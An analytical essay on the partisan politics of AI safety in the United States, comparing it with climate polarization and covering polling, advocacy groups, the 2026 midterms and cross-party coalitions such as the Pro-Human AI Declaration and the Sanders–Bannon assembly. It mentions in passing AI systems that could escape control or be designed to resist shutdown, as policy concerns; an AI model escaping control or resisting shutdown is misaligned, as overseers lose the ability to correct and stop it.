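In the late 1990s, just under half of Democrats and just under half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The shares were about 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in 2001, about 70% and 30% in 2010, and 82% and 29% in 2021. Most of the gap had opened by 2010.

Politicians' cues explain part of the split. In autumn 1997 President Bill Clinton campaigned for action on global warming before the Kyoto climate talks. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that it had divided the public. Strong Democrats moved towards the president's view and strong Republicans moved away from it, so average opinion barely changed.

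The messages that made Republicans more skeptical about climate change may have come mostly from Democrats. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of climate news and found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common and clearer than those from Republican ones. Republican skepticism tended to rise after the Democratic messages. This timing doesn't prove that the messages caused the skepticism, but it should worry anyone who hopes to make Bernie Sanders the best-known voice on AI safety, because Republicans might disagree with him even if their own leaders don't tell them to.

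Industry also worked to create doubt about climate change. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Robert Brulle later identified 91 organisations that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income was about $900 million a year, though they spent much of it on other subjects.

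The remedies made this work easier, because a carbon tax raises the price of driving and heating and threatens whole towns that depend on coal or oil. Dislike of the remedies was originally bipartisan. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still wanted to cap emissions. But only eight House Republicans voted for a cap in 2009, and within a few years a Republican who voted for one risked losing a primary.

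### Where AI differs from the climate

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. In November 2025, the political reporter David Weigel wrote that worries about AI were still widespread "without an anchor in one party" (Weigel (2025), *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). In August 2026, he described how the backlash against data centers had turned both Democrats and Republicans into AI skeptics (Weigel (2026), *The year tech started losing*). Data centers are visible and local, so a conservative can oppose one planned near her house without prompting from a national politician.

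The AI industry is also divided over regulation, as the oil industry never was. Oil companies sometimes endorsed a carbon tax, but none spent tens of millions of dollars electing people who would impose one. In AI, Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, among others, spends money to elect candidates who want light regulation. Public First, founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, backs stricter rules. It received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

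Limits on the most advanced AI would also affect voters less at first than limits on carbon. Carbon limits can raise fuel prices, which most people would notice within a week, but few would notice that a company had delayed its next model. This difference may shrink as more people depend on AI at work. A pause that seemed to let China win could also provoke much the same resentment as the climate treaty.

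Politicians have already divided over AI regulation more than voters have. In *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, the consultancy Penta scored 2026 candidates on a scale from −100, for the most regulation of AI, to +100, for the least. Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, and the parties overlapped only slightly near the middle. The scores cover AI regulation in general, so they may reflect views on copyright or business rather than on catastrophic risk. But voters take cues from politicians, and on this measure Republican voters who followed theirs would move some way toward favoring less regulation.

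### An experiment in three countries

By late 2024 no major party in the United States or Europe had made AI a central issue, although many voters expected it to destroy jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient finding afterwards.

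The researchers assigned 3,304 people to read nothing and divided the rest among three statements by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

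Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and could sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, compared with reading no statement.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
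| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

A political argument about AI could therefore change what people wanted without making them more willing to act. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to what a left-wing politician might say, didn't reduce mobilization, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces it is too broad. Support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the pessimistic statement didn't turn people against those companies in particular.

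The statements also tended to soften people's earlier opinions. The optimistic one mostly affected pessimists, while the pessimistic one raised worries about jobs most among optimists. If people had answered on partisan instinct, each side would probably have dismissed the statement it disliked. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced petition. The researchers found no significant differences by country or political ideology, though the statements did push some groups further apart, including people over 65.

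They suggest that populist parties had little to gain from taking an extreme position on AI because the public's views were moderate. Parties also couldn't tell which voters would gain or lose from the technology, so they didn't know what to promise to whom.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about framing AI safety for the left. The statements were about jobs and automation rather than loss of control. They differed in the politician's view of technology, not in party, so the experiment didn't test the party cues that Cohen found so powerful. The effects had also vanished when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. A party that campaigns on AI for years, against opponents who respond, could have quite different effects.

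### Staying out of other fights

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who announces that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the earth, and who spends her free time posting about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may be correct, but people will start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. The essay asks AI safety advocates to avoid politics that their goal doesn't require, such as immigration or the Middle East. They can't avoid politics entirely, because they want governments to regulate some of the richest companies in the world.

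The essay recommends that safety organisations take no official position on other subjects, that their public figures keep their views on unrelated causes private, and that the movement recruit champions on both the left and the right. It also recommends giving each side its own reason to care. Arguments about corporate power fit this advice as long as someone is also making a conservative case.

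Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence might be easier for Republicans to support than his bill for a moratorium on data centers. A Republican who feared losing control of AI could vote for the ban without accepting anything else on the left's agenda, but supporting the moratorium would also mean accepting its conditions on jobs and shared profits.

The essay partly blames climate activists for the partisan split over climate, because they commented on every fashionable cause and so confirmed Republican suspicions that climate policy was part of a left-wing package. The Gallup figures are evidence against this as a main explanation, since the gap had already reached about 40 points by 2010, nearly a decade before the Green New Deal tied climate policy to guaranteed jobs and health care. Staying silent on other subjects might help AI safety a little, but it wouldn't stop a hostile industry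 or a president from making the issue partisan.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that a movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the number stops falling. Nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction, so an AI safety movement has no shared measure to justify changing its demands. The people who join will often be motivated more by jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies than by AI safety, and they may end up deciding what the movement demands.

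In September 2025, for example, he wrote that a movement that had formed around a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations would already have an unworkable demand. A year later Sanders and Casar chose the same number for their pause. The yearly adjustment in their bill partly answers his objection, but their choice of number fits his prediction that popular campaigns would hold on to outdated rules.

Leicht also fears that organisers would undermine existing support. Senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed ordinary people opposed it. If opponents could trace voters' phone calls to a campaign funded by AI safety donors, he thinks politicians would discount those calls and perhaps later ones too. Researchers with no ties to the protesters could also lose access when a protest goes badly. He would prefer narrow groups that represent a specific constituency,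 such as young people, artists or workers.

People who want a broad movement have a strong democratic argument that, if AI might kill everyone, a small circle of experts in Washington has no special right to decide who hears about it. Leicht doesn't dispute that people should be free to organise, but objects to specialists creating a movement as a strategy. Most movements have had organisers and donors, though, and politicians didn't ignore the trade unions for having them.

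### Opportunism towards either party

After Trump's election in 2024, many AI policy groups began to describe their proposals as ways to beat China or put America first. Leicht argued in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that Republicans would see through this, and that groups that had spent years working with Democrats would lose their reputation as neutral experts without becoming trusted allies. To convince Republicans, they would have to make commitments that Democrats would remember, and the next Democratic administration might then undo what they had achieved.

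Advocates who borrow a political camp's language can also help policies they oppose. For months, advocacy groups had repeated that America must win the AI race. In May 2025 the administration used the same argument to scrap Biden's limits on chip exports and allow large sales to the Middle East, which most of these groups thought unwise.

The same reasoning applies to groups that start attacking billionaires only after a Democratic victory, though it is less of a problem for those that already held that view. Leicht accepts that some organisations naturally fit with one party, and suggests that those with little to offer Republicans could help write the Democrats' platform. A union that has fought automation for decades can attack AI companies without seeming insincere, but an AI safety group with donors from the technology industry might look opportunistic.

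By April 2026 Leicht was discussing the left-wing pitch itself, in *Seductive Salience*. He thought Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI anyway, because doing so fitted their broader claim that unrestrained corporations threaten humanity. In his view, safety advocates had introduced them to the subject sooner and influenced what they said about it. He admitted that this "sounds a lot like success", but thought it had produced an unsound bill with almost no chance of passing. Its prospects, he argued, would now depend on what voters thought of democratic socialism.

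He also argues more generally that public attention makes AI policy less predictable. It helps to stop a bill, because people can oppose it for completely different reasons, as they did with the moratorium on state laws, but it helps less with writing one, because the same people have to agree on what they want. He would therefore keep subjects that need precise rules out of the public debate for as long as possible. That has become harder since AI agents broke into companies and the president called warnings of extinction a hoax.

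### The case for accepting partisanship

The writer titotal, from the effective altruism community, thinks advocates are deluding themselves if they expect careful wording to keep AI out of party politics. Titotal argues that AI's promoters have already sided with the right, so resistance to AI will gather on the left, which is receptive because it is hostile to big business and supports regulation. If AI safety advocates refuse to join, titotal predicts that another left-wing movement will form without them and have no particular interest in their concerns.

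The prediction about the left seems accurate, given Leicht's account of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The claim about the industry is only partly right. By September 2026 the Democratic arm of Leading the Future had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries, according to The New Republic, so the industry was spending to win allies in both parties. Technology executives don't control the right's opinions either, as their quarrel with Trump's supporters over visas for skilled workers showed.

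Even if titotal is right, advocates should not necessarily concentrate on the left. If the left will oppose the AI companies whatever happens, an extra hour of persuasion may achieve more among conservatives, who could still go either way. The better argument for working with the left is that advocates could influence its demands. Without them, a left-wing movement might win higher taxes on data centers and stricter labor rules but do nothing about AI systems that escape control.

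Some people argue that an alliance with the left would be good for AI safety. A reply to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that safety-minded people who kept away from the left lacked its distrust of commercial motives, went to work for AI companies and so helped to start the race they feared. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against concentrated power and wealth, which advocates would build at town halls and in churches and unions. It also suggests working with movements like No Kings, which organised mass protests against Trump. That could bring in many people, but it would also signal to Trump’s supporters that AI safety had sided against him.

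A party that owns an issue can also get a lot done on it. Patrick Egan argued in 2013 that parties come to own issues by spending money and passing laws on them when in power, not because voters prefer their policies. A former member of Biden's technology staff regrets that the administration had a policy project on AI but never "a political one" (The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*). The administration's executive order on AI had no large group of voters behind it when Trump revoked it.

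Climate policy shows both the benefit and the risk of tying a cause to one party. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022 without any Republican votes, which they could do because their voters had made climate a priority. In 2025 Republicans cut much of it in the same tax and spending bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. Partisan laws sometimes last longer when many people benefit from them. Democrats also passed Obama's health care law without Republican votes, in 2010, but the Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017 failed after millions of people had come to depend on it. An AI safety law would have few such defenders, because people wouldn't know if a company's safety testing had saved their lives.

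### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), counts 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

AI was probably not the reason for the Democrats' gains in 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but people can call many things a major factor, and some of these voters were presumably thinking of their electricity bills. A cause tied to the Democrats would therefore have lost power in 2024 and gained it in 2026 for reasons mostly unrelated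 to the cause.

Political groups on both sides claimed success. Public First spent more than $63 million and saw ten of its 17 congressional candidates elected, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and saw 41 of 48 elected (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates had safe seats. It also spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Industry-funded opposition can thus help defeat an AI safety advocate even within the party that is supposed to be most receptive to the cause.

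The results on data centers don't look partisan. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. But Ohio voted for Trump three times, so the results there are a reason to doubt that only Democrats want limits. The votes are much weaker evidence of opinion on superintelligence, which was not on the ballot.

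### How far a Democratic majority can go

Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican help. They will control hearings and subpoenas from January, and House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five leading companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* They can also do more in the states. WilmerHale notes that Democrats took five attorney general offices from Republicans, which gives them more power to enforce consumer protection laws against AI companies. It also thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws.

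Passing a federal law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. Trump can then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Congress can pass some taxes and spending with a simple majority, so Sanders's tax on AI companies could in principle avoid the filibuster, though the president could still veto it. A licensing system or a ban on superintelligence almost certainly couldn't avoid the filibuster.

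Democrats don't agree among themselves either. National Law Review describes their proposals as ranging from technical standards to a federal charter like those that banks need. It predicts that bipartisan bills, such as those on children's safety and chip exports, will have the best chance of passing.

Hashim is more hopeful. He expects a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027, because the election defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump and may make Trump more willing to sign. He wrote this the morning after the election, when he thought Democrats might have 56 senators and would need only four Republicans. Two weeks later, Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, which suggests the defeat had not made him more willing to sign such a law.

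In October Evan Swarztrauber, a former Republican telecommunications adviser, predicted that a Democratic wave big enough to win the Senate could push Republicans in Congress towards tougher AI bills (Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026)). If so, a partisan victory would make AI policy less partisan, the opposite of what the climate precedent suggests. But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, moved towards the voters by freezing new data center connections to the power grid in August, and still lost in November.

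Leicht predicted in January that the best time to pass a federal law would be a short period after the midterms, when both parties would want an achievement to show (Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). He expected that period to end around late 2027, as presidential candidates began using AI to set themselves apart and lost interest in solving the problem. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants her party to deliver safeguards without waiting for 2028 (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

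Waiting would let Democrats write a stricter law if they won the presidency and kept Congress, though they would still have to win 60 Senate votes or abolish the filibuster. Waiting would also mean at least two more years without such a law. For someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive before 2029, a weaker bill that Trump would sign is better than a stronger one that has to wait for his successor.

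## How have people tried to build support across party lines?

Democrats will almost certainly need Republican votes to pass an AI law before 2029, and probably Trump's signature too. Advocates have tried three ways of winning support in both parties. They have given everyone the same message, given each side its own message from someone on that side, and persuaded political opponents to appear together.

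### One message for everyone

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, began his career in environmental policy and doesn't want AI to become polarized as climate change did. "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs," he says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

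A message can avoid offending either party and still motivate few people. In March 2026, the founder of PauseAI US spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the protesters as mostly men and nearly all white. One carried a sign reading "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which would confuse anyone who didn't know that GPUs are the chips that run AI.

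The Team Human campaign began on 3 October 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, more than 60 well-known creators lead it, including Mark Rober, who makes videos about engineering, and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Few viewers would take Rober's opinion as a sign of their party's position. But the campaign's demand for an international agreement to slow AI down could still divide the parties, since six in ten Republicans told Fox News in May that the United States should regulate AI on its own.

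Sometimes a message from one side appeals to the other without any changes. When Sanders described his fears about AI in the Guardian, a conservative writer who had worked to stop Sanders's health care and climate plans thought, "This sounds like something I could have written!" The writer's Blaze Media article, *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, expresses the same alarm about job losses, privacy and "unaccountable tech oligarchs". The writer had already spent years fighting what conservatives see as censorship by technology companies.

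Agreement was easy in this case for two reasons. The writer already shared Sanders's concern about automation, having helped the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck with a 2023 book that gave the same warning. Sanders's article also demanded that Congress act without saying how. The writer was reluctant to call for new regulation and expected to disagree with Sanders about remedies. Within months Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centers and half-public ownership of the largest AI companies.

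### A speech to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thought conservatives needed their own argument for AI safety. He believed most AI safety advocates lean left and were ignoring potential allies while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees and had helped raise JD Vance's profile before he became a senator. Miller introduced himself as "a conservative, a patriot, and a parent". He later posted the speech on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

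Miller began with extinction, which he considers more likely than not if anyone builds superintelligence. But he had noticed that many people find this danger too speculative or too distant to worry about. He therefore spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived and the companies got what they wanted:

- **Education:** AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values".
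- **Work:** AI systems would take every job, like immigrants who never assimilated, and families would live on welfare.
- **Marriage:** People would find AI partners so attractive that no human could compete.
- **Religion:** Atheist developers would replace God with a "sand-god", so called because silicon chips come from sand.

He asked his listeners to support ending the development of superintelligence worldwide through strict regulation and treaties. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatize anyone trying to build it, treating them as traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith".

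A trade unionist would agree with part of this. Miller predicts that AI companies will collect all the income while everyone else depends on their willingness to pay taxes, which is close to the left's fear of owners who no longer need workers. But he casts godless liberals, more than capitalists, as the villains. He also sees living on government payments as humiliating, whereas Sanders wants to send every American a dividend from AI. The comparison with immigrants would probably alienate most left-wing listeners.

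Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, expected to like Miller's speech because he thought it was a good idea to address conservatives in terms of their own values. But he objected that Miller had demonized everyone involved with AI, including much of the AI safety community. Miller had included "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among those he said worship superintelligence. Sotala thought anyone persuaded by the speech would discount the people who had done the most work on the problem. Miller replied that the community was naive, that technical safety work often just made companies look responsible, and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have".

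Sotala later objected that Miller had described AI as something liberals were doing to conservatives, even though he said he didn't want it to become a partisan issue. A liberal who heard this, Sotala said, might decide that using AI against conservatives was a good idea, or support AI just because conservatives hated it. Miller answered that he wanted arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values. He would talk to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and to liberals about economic inequality.

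Sotala agreed with that aim but thought Miller could pursue it without partisan language. Sotala would have told conservatives that even liberals were worried about what chatbots were doing to relationships. He also doubted Miller's claim that the big AI companies wanted people to have their closest relationships with machines. After another reader objected, he accepted that the claim partly fitted Meta as well as Elon Musk's xAI.

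Sotala's version keeps the conservative subject matter but no longer blames liberals. That seems wise, because a speech rarely reaches only its intended audience. The Verge and the Financial Times covered AI at the conference, and Miller published the speech himself. The history of climate politics also suggests that people react against messages from the other party. But polls have not shown the backlash Sotala feared. Democrats were more hostile to AI than Republicans in 2026, though probably few Democrats had heard of Miller.

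Miller judged the speech a success because it brought good questions and interest from conservative media. Joe Allen interviewed him for *War Room*, the programme hosted by Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. However, the audience also heard about AI from other speakers at the conference. Senator Josh Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment, and others discussed AI censorship and attempts to replace humanity with machines. Miller may have shifted some listeners' concern from those issues to extinction, but nobody surveyed them before and after.

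### Organisers and donors for each side

Humans First, an advocacy group that Allen co-founded, employs separate organisers for the left and the right. Alex McCoy is its "Head of Left Coalition". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* identifies Amy Kremer as the group's director of conservative coalitions. Kremer helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

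McCoy makes something close to the corporate-power argument. He told Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco would never bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would. He calls these worries symptoms, and says the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who want to concentrate power in their companies. He argues that because the AI safety movement can't match the industry's money, it has to ally with groups that have their own power.

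NBC News described a Humans First meeting of about 75 New Yorkers, who ranged from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists. At an event that Spitfire News attended in a church, the audience seemed to lean liberal, and some people wore merchandise for Zohran Mamdani, New York's socialist mayor. The group's three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing organising. Allen sat in a back corner and didn't speak. Allen's silence may have been tactful, but a Trump supporter there could reasonably have concluded that the group was left-wing.

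The group wants politicians to refuse money from 11 companies it calls "Big AI". Anthropic is on the list, although it is a major donor to Public First, which backs stricter AI rules. A candidate could therefore want the same laws as both groups and still have to choose between them.

Public First uses separate messages for each party. It supports Democrats through a committee called Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values. The industry's network, Leading the Future, also has a committee for each party and leaders from both. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* names the leaders as Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who heads a consulting firm that works for Republicans. This spending may stop AI from becoming a simple contest between the parties, because it rewards politicians in each party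 for taking either side of the AI debate.

### From one sentence to 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause, has tried hardest to bring political opponents together. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hundreds of public figures signed the statement, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

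The signatories included Bannon, Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also cited Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early adviser to Trump, as a sign of concern on the religious right. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher.) The one-sentence statement gave no political reason for a ban, so Bannon and Rice could both sign it without agreeing on anything else.

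A more ambitious project began in January 2026, when the institute invited about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Verge's account, partly reposted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. People who had once urged Sanders to run for president were in the same room as pro-Trump commentators.

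The institute had invited technology executives to its best-known earlier conference, held at Asilomar, California, in 2017, but this time it excluded the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who works for the institute, said corporate influence had dominated previous discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. Excluding companies probably also made agreement easier, because the guests could criticise them without being challenged.

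Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, who was there, writes that she had never met 97% of the people in the room, among them religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been hurt or killed by AI. One mother, whose child died after an encounter with a chatbot, moved her to tears. Bracy came away thinking that the left relies too heavily on terms such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She still wants limits on corporate power, but now thinks progressives have to connect them to what people feel about being human.

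In March the institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles, grouped under five headings, include concerns from both sides. Conservatives get protection for families, faith communities and religious practice. The left gets opposition to AI monopolies and bailouts, and a promise that everyone will share in the prosperity AI creates. AI safety advocates get off-switches, independent oversight, a ban on systems designed to resist shutdown, and the October demand about superintelligence. By the institute's count, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed.

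The principles avoid the subjects most likely to divide the signatories. They don't mention China or immigration, and they don't explain how anyone would share the prosperity. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and added its own statement calling for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a role for workers in designing AI. It also said that AI can't replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require.

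That reservation is awkward for the declaration, because its preamble warns that companies are racing to replace humans in most jobs. A trade unionist can support the same rules as an AI safety advocate while doubting the danger the advocate cares about most. This helps build a coalition, but it means that a long list of signatures is much better evidence that people dislike the industry's plans than that they expect to lose control of AI.

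### What Sanders and Bannon agreed on

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" for nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. Sanders spoke, and Bannon spoke directly after him. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the other announced speakers included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican; Greg Casar of the Congressional Progressive Caucus; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The day before the assembly, Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax.

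WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, found little sign that the two men agreed on how to regulate AI. The table shows each man's position.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the industry? | Leaders who want profit make the decisions, and the public has almost no say | "Oligarchs" have money and power but not the public's trust |
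| How serious is the danger? | AI could surpass human intelligence and escape control | He is no "doomer", but AI leaders have put the nation and mankind in jeopardy |
| Who should act? | Congress, by permanently banning superintelligence | The president, because Congress would take too long |
| What about China? | Trump should negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American chips and technology, and remove Chinese nationals from laboratories |

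The two men's views were closest on corporate power. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes Bannon as echoing Sanders when he said, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." Bannon evidently doesn't need a separate conservative analogy to balance the left's comparison between AI and corporations, although the commenter on LessWrong had assumed that conservatives would. A nationalist can attack billionaires for ignoring ordinary Americans much as a socialist attacks them for exploiting workers.

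Sanders and Bannon disagree about China, which matters because a pause would do little good unless it covered every serious competitor. Sanders wants China's government to help stop the race, while Bannon wants to "quarantine" the American industry from China before turning to regulation at home. It would be hard to pursue both policies at once, because a treaty would probably require inspections and a good deal of cooperation between experts in the two countries.

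Still, Bannon has an answer for Republicans worried about China that Sanders lacks. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that weekend that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Someone who believes that export controls will keep China behind can accept a slower pace at home. If the controls fail, though, the United States would have slowed down alone. And a union leader or progressive politician could hardly support removing researchers from their jobs because of their nationality.

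Miller, who is as conservative as most of Bannon's audience, also wants a treaty, so the split is not simply between left and right. He told the national conservatives that America and China were "racing off a cliff" and could easily agree to stop once both realised it. He may be right, but most of the difficulty is getting both governments to realise it at the same time.

Trump and Xi met the following week. Axios reported that the United States then announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. These steps are closer to Sanders's approach than to Bannon's but far short of a pause.

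### The objection to sharing a stage with the far right

Part of the left thinks Sanders should not have been there. *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), an article on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, accuses him and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten of making fascists respectable. It argues that by appearing with Bannon and Kremer they confused people who oppose Trump and made them less likely to act. It notes that Blackburn, one of the speakers, had promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships".

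The website isn't typical of the left, since it attacks Sanders and the unions on most subjects, but a reader with no sympathy for Trotskyism could share the concern. Someone who considers Trump's movement a more immediate danger than AI has good reason not to lend credibility to Bannon, its best-known strategist. Bannon also wants Trump to deal with AI by executive action, which would give more power over the technology to a president many on the left consider a threat to democracy. Bannon didn't have to moderate his views on immigration in return for his place on the stage.

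The article also says that the institute takes money from the sort of billionaires its speakers denounced. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. That is a fair criticism of the speeches, but Musk now owns an AI company whose work the institute wants to restrict, so his donation doesn't seem to have bought him much influence. The article adds that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a Swedish outlet that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute has said that it withdrew the offer after looking into the foundation and paid nothing.

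The organisers defended the event on its web page, writing that "centering our common humanity" created trust and helped people solve problems together. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing". Sanders told the assembly that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie".

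None of this rebuts the charge that the event helped Bannon. Bracy's more practical reason for taking part is that the populist right is already building its own programme on AI. If she is right, staying away wouldn't reduce Bannon's influence on AI, and politicians would hear less from unions and civil rights groups. The prediction that such alliances would weaken opposition to Trump also looks doubtful after the Democrats' gains in the midterms, though a single invitation-only event could hardly have affected that result.

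The speakers kept their partisan loyalties. Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios beforehand that she hoped Democrats would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and that this would help "turn the tide" in the election.

### The 99–1 vote

The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 against it on 1 July 2025. This was the most impressive cross-party result, and it came before Miller's speech and all three of the institute's projects.

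Blackburn was central to its defeat. She first negotiated a five-year ban with exceptions for laws like Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Critics including Bannon and child safety groups attacked the compromise, and she abandoned it within about a day. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in moving to delete the ban. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to delete it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against deletion.

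The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it in public. Those who really opposed it had different reasons, such as protecting children, musicians or states' rights. Trump continued the effort without Congress in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

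AI safety groups had lobbied against the ban, but so had many others, including Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Nobody can say how many votes the AI safety groups changed. The episode suggests that conservative messengers mattered, since Blackburn gave up a deal with a fellow Republican after criticism from her own side as well as from child safety advocates.

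### What followed the assembly

Republicans and Democrats had also sponsored AI bills together before the institute's meetings. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023. In September 2025, shortly before the statement on superintelligence, they introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Blumenthal and Blackburn appeared at the assembly a year later, so the institute was partly gathering politicians who had already worked across party lines on AI. The bill that followed most directly was the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence. Its two lead sponsors were both from the left and had announced it 12 days before the assembly.

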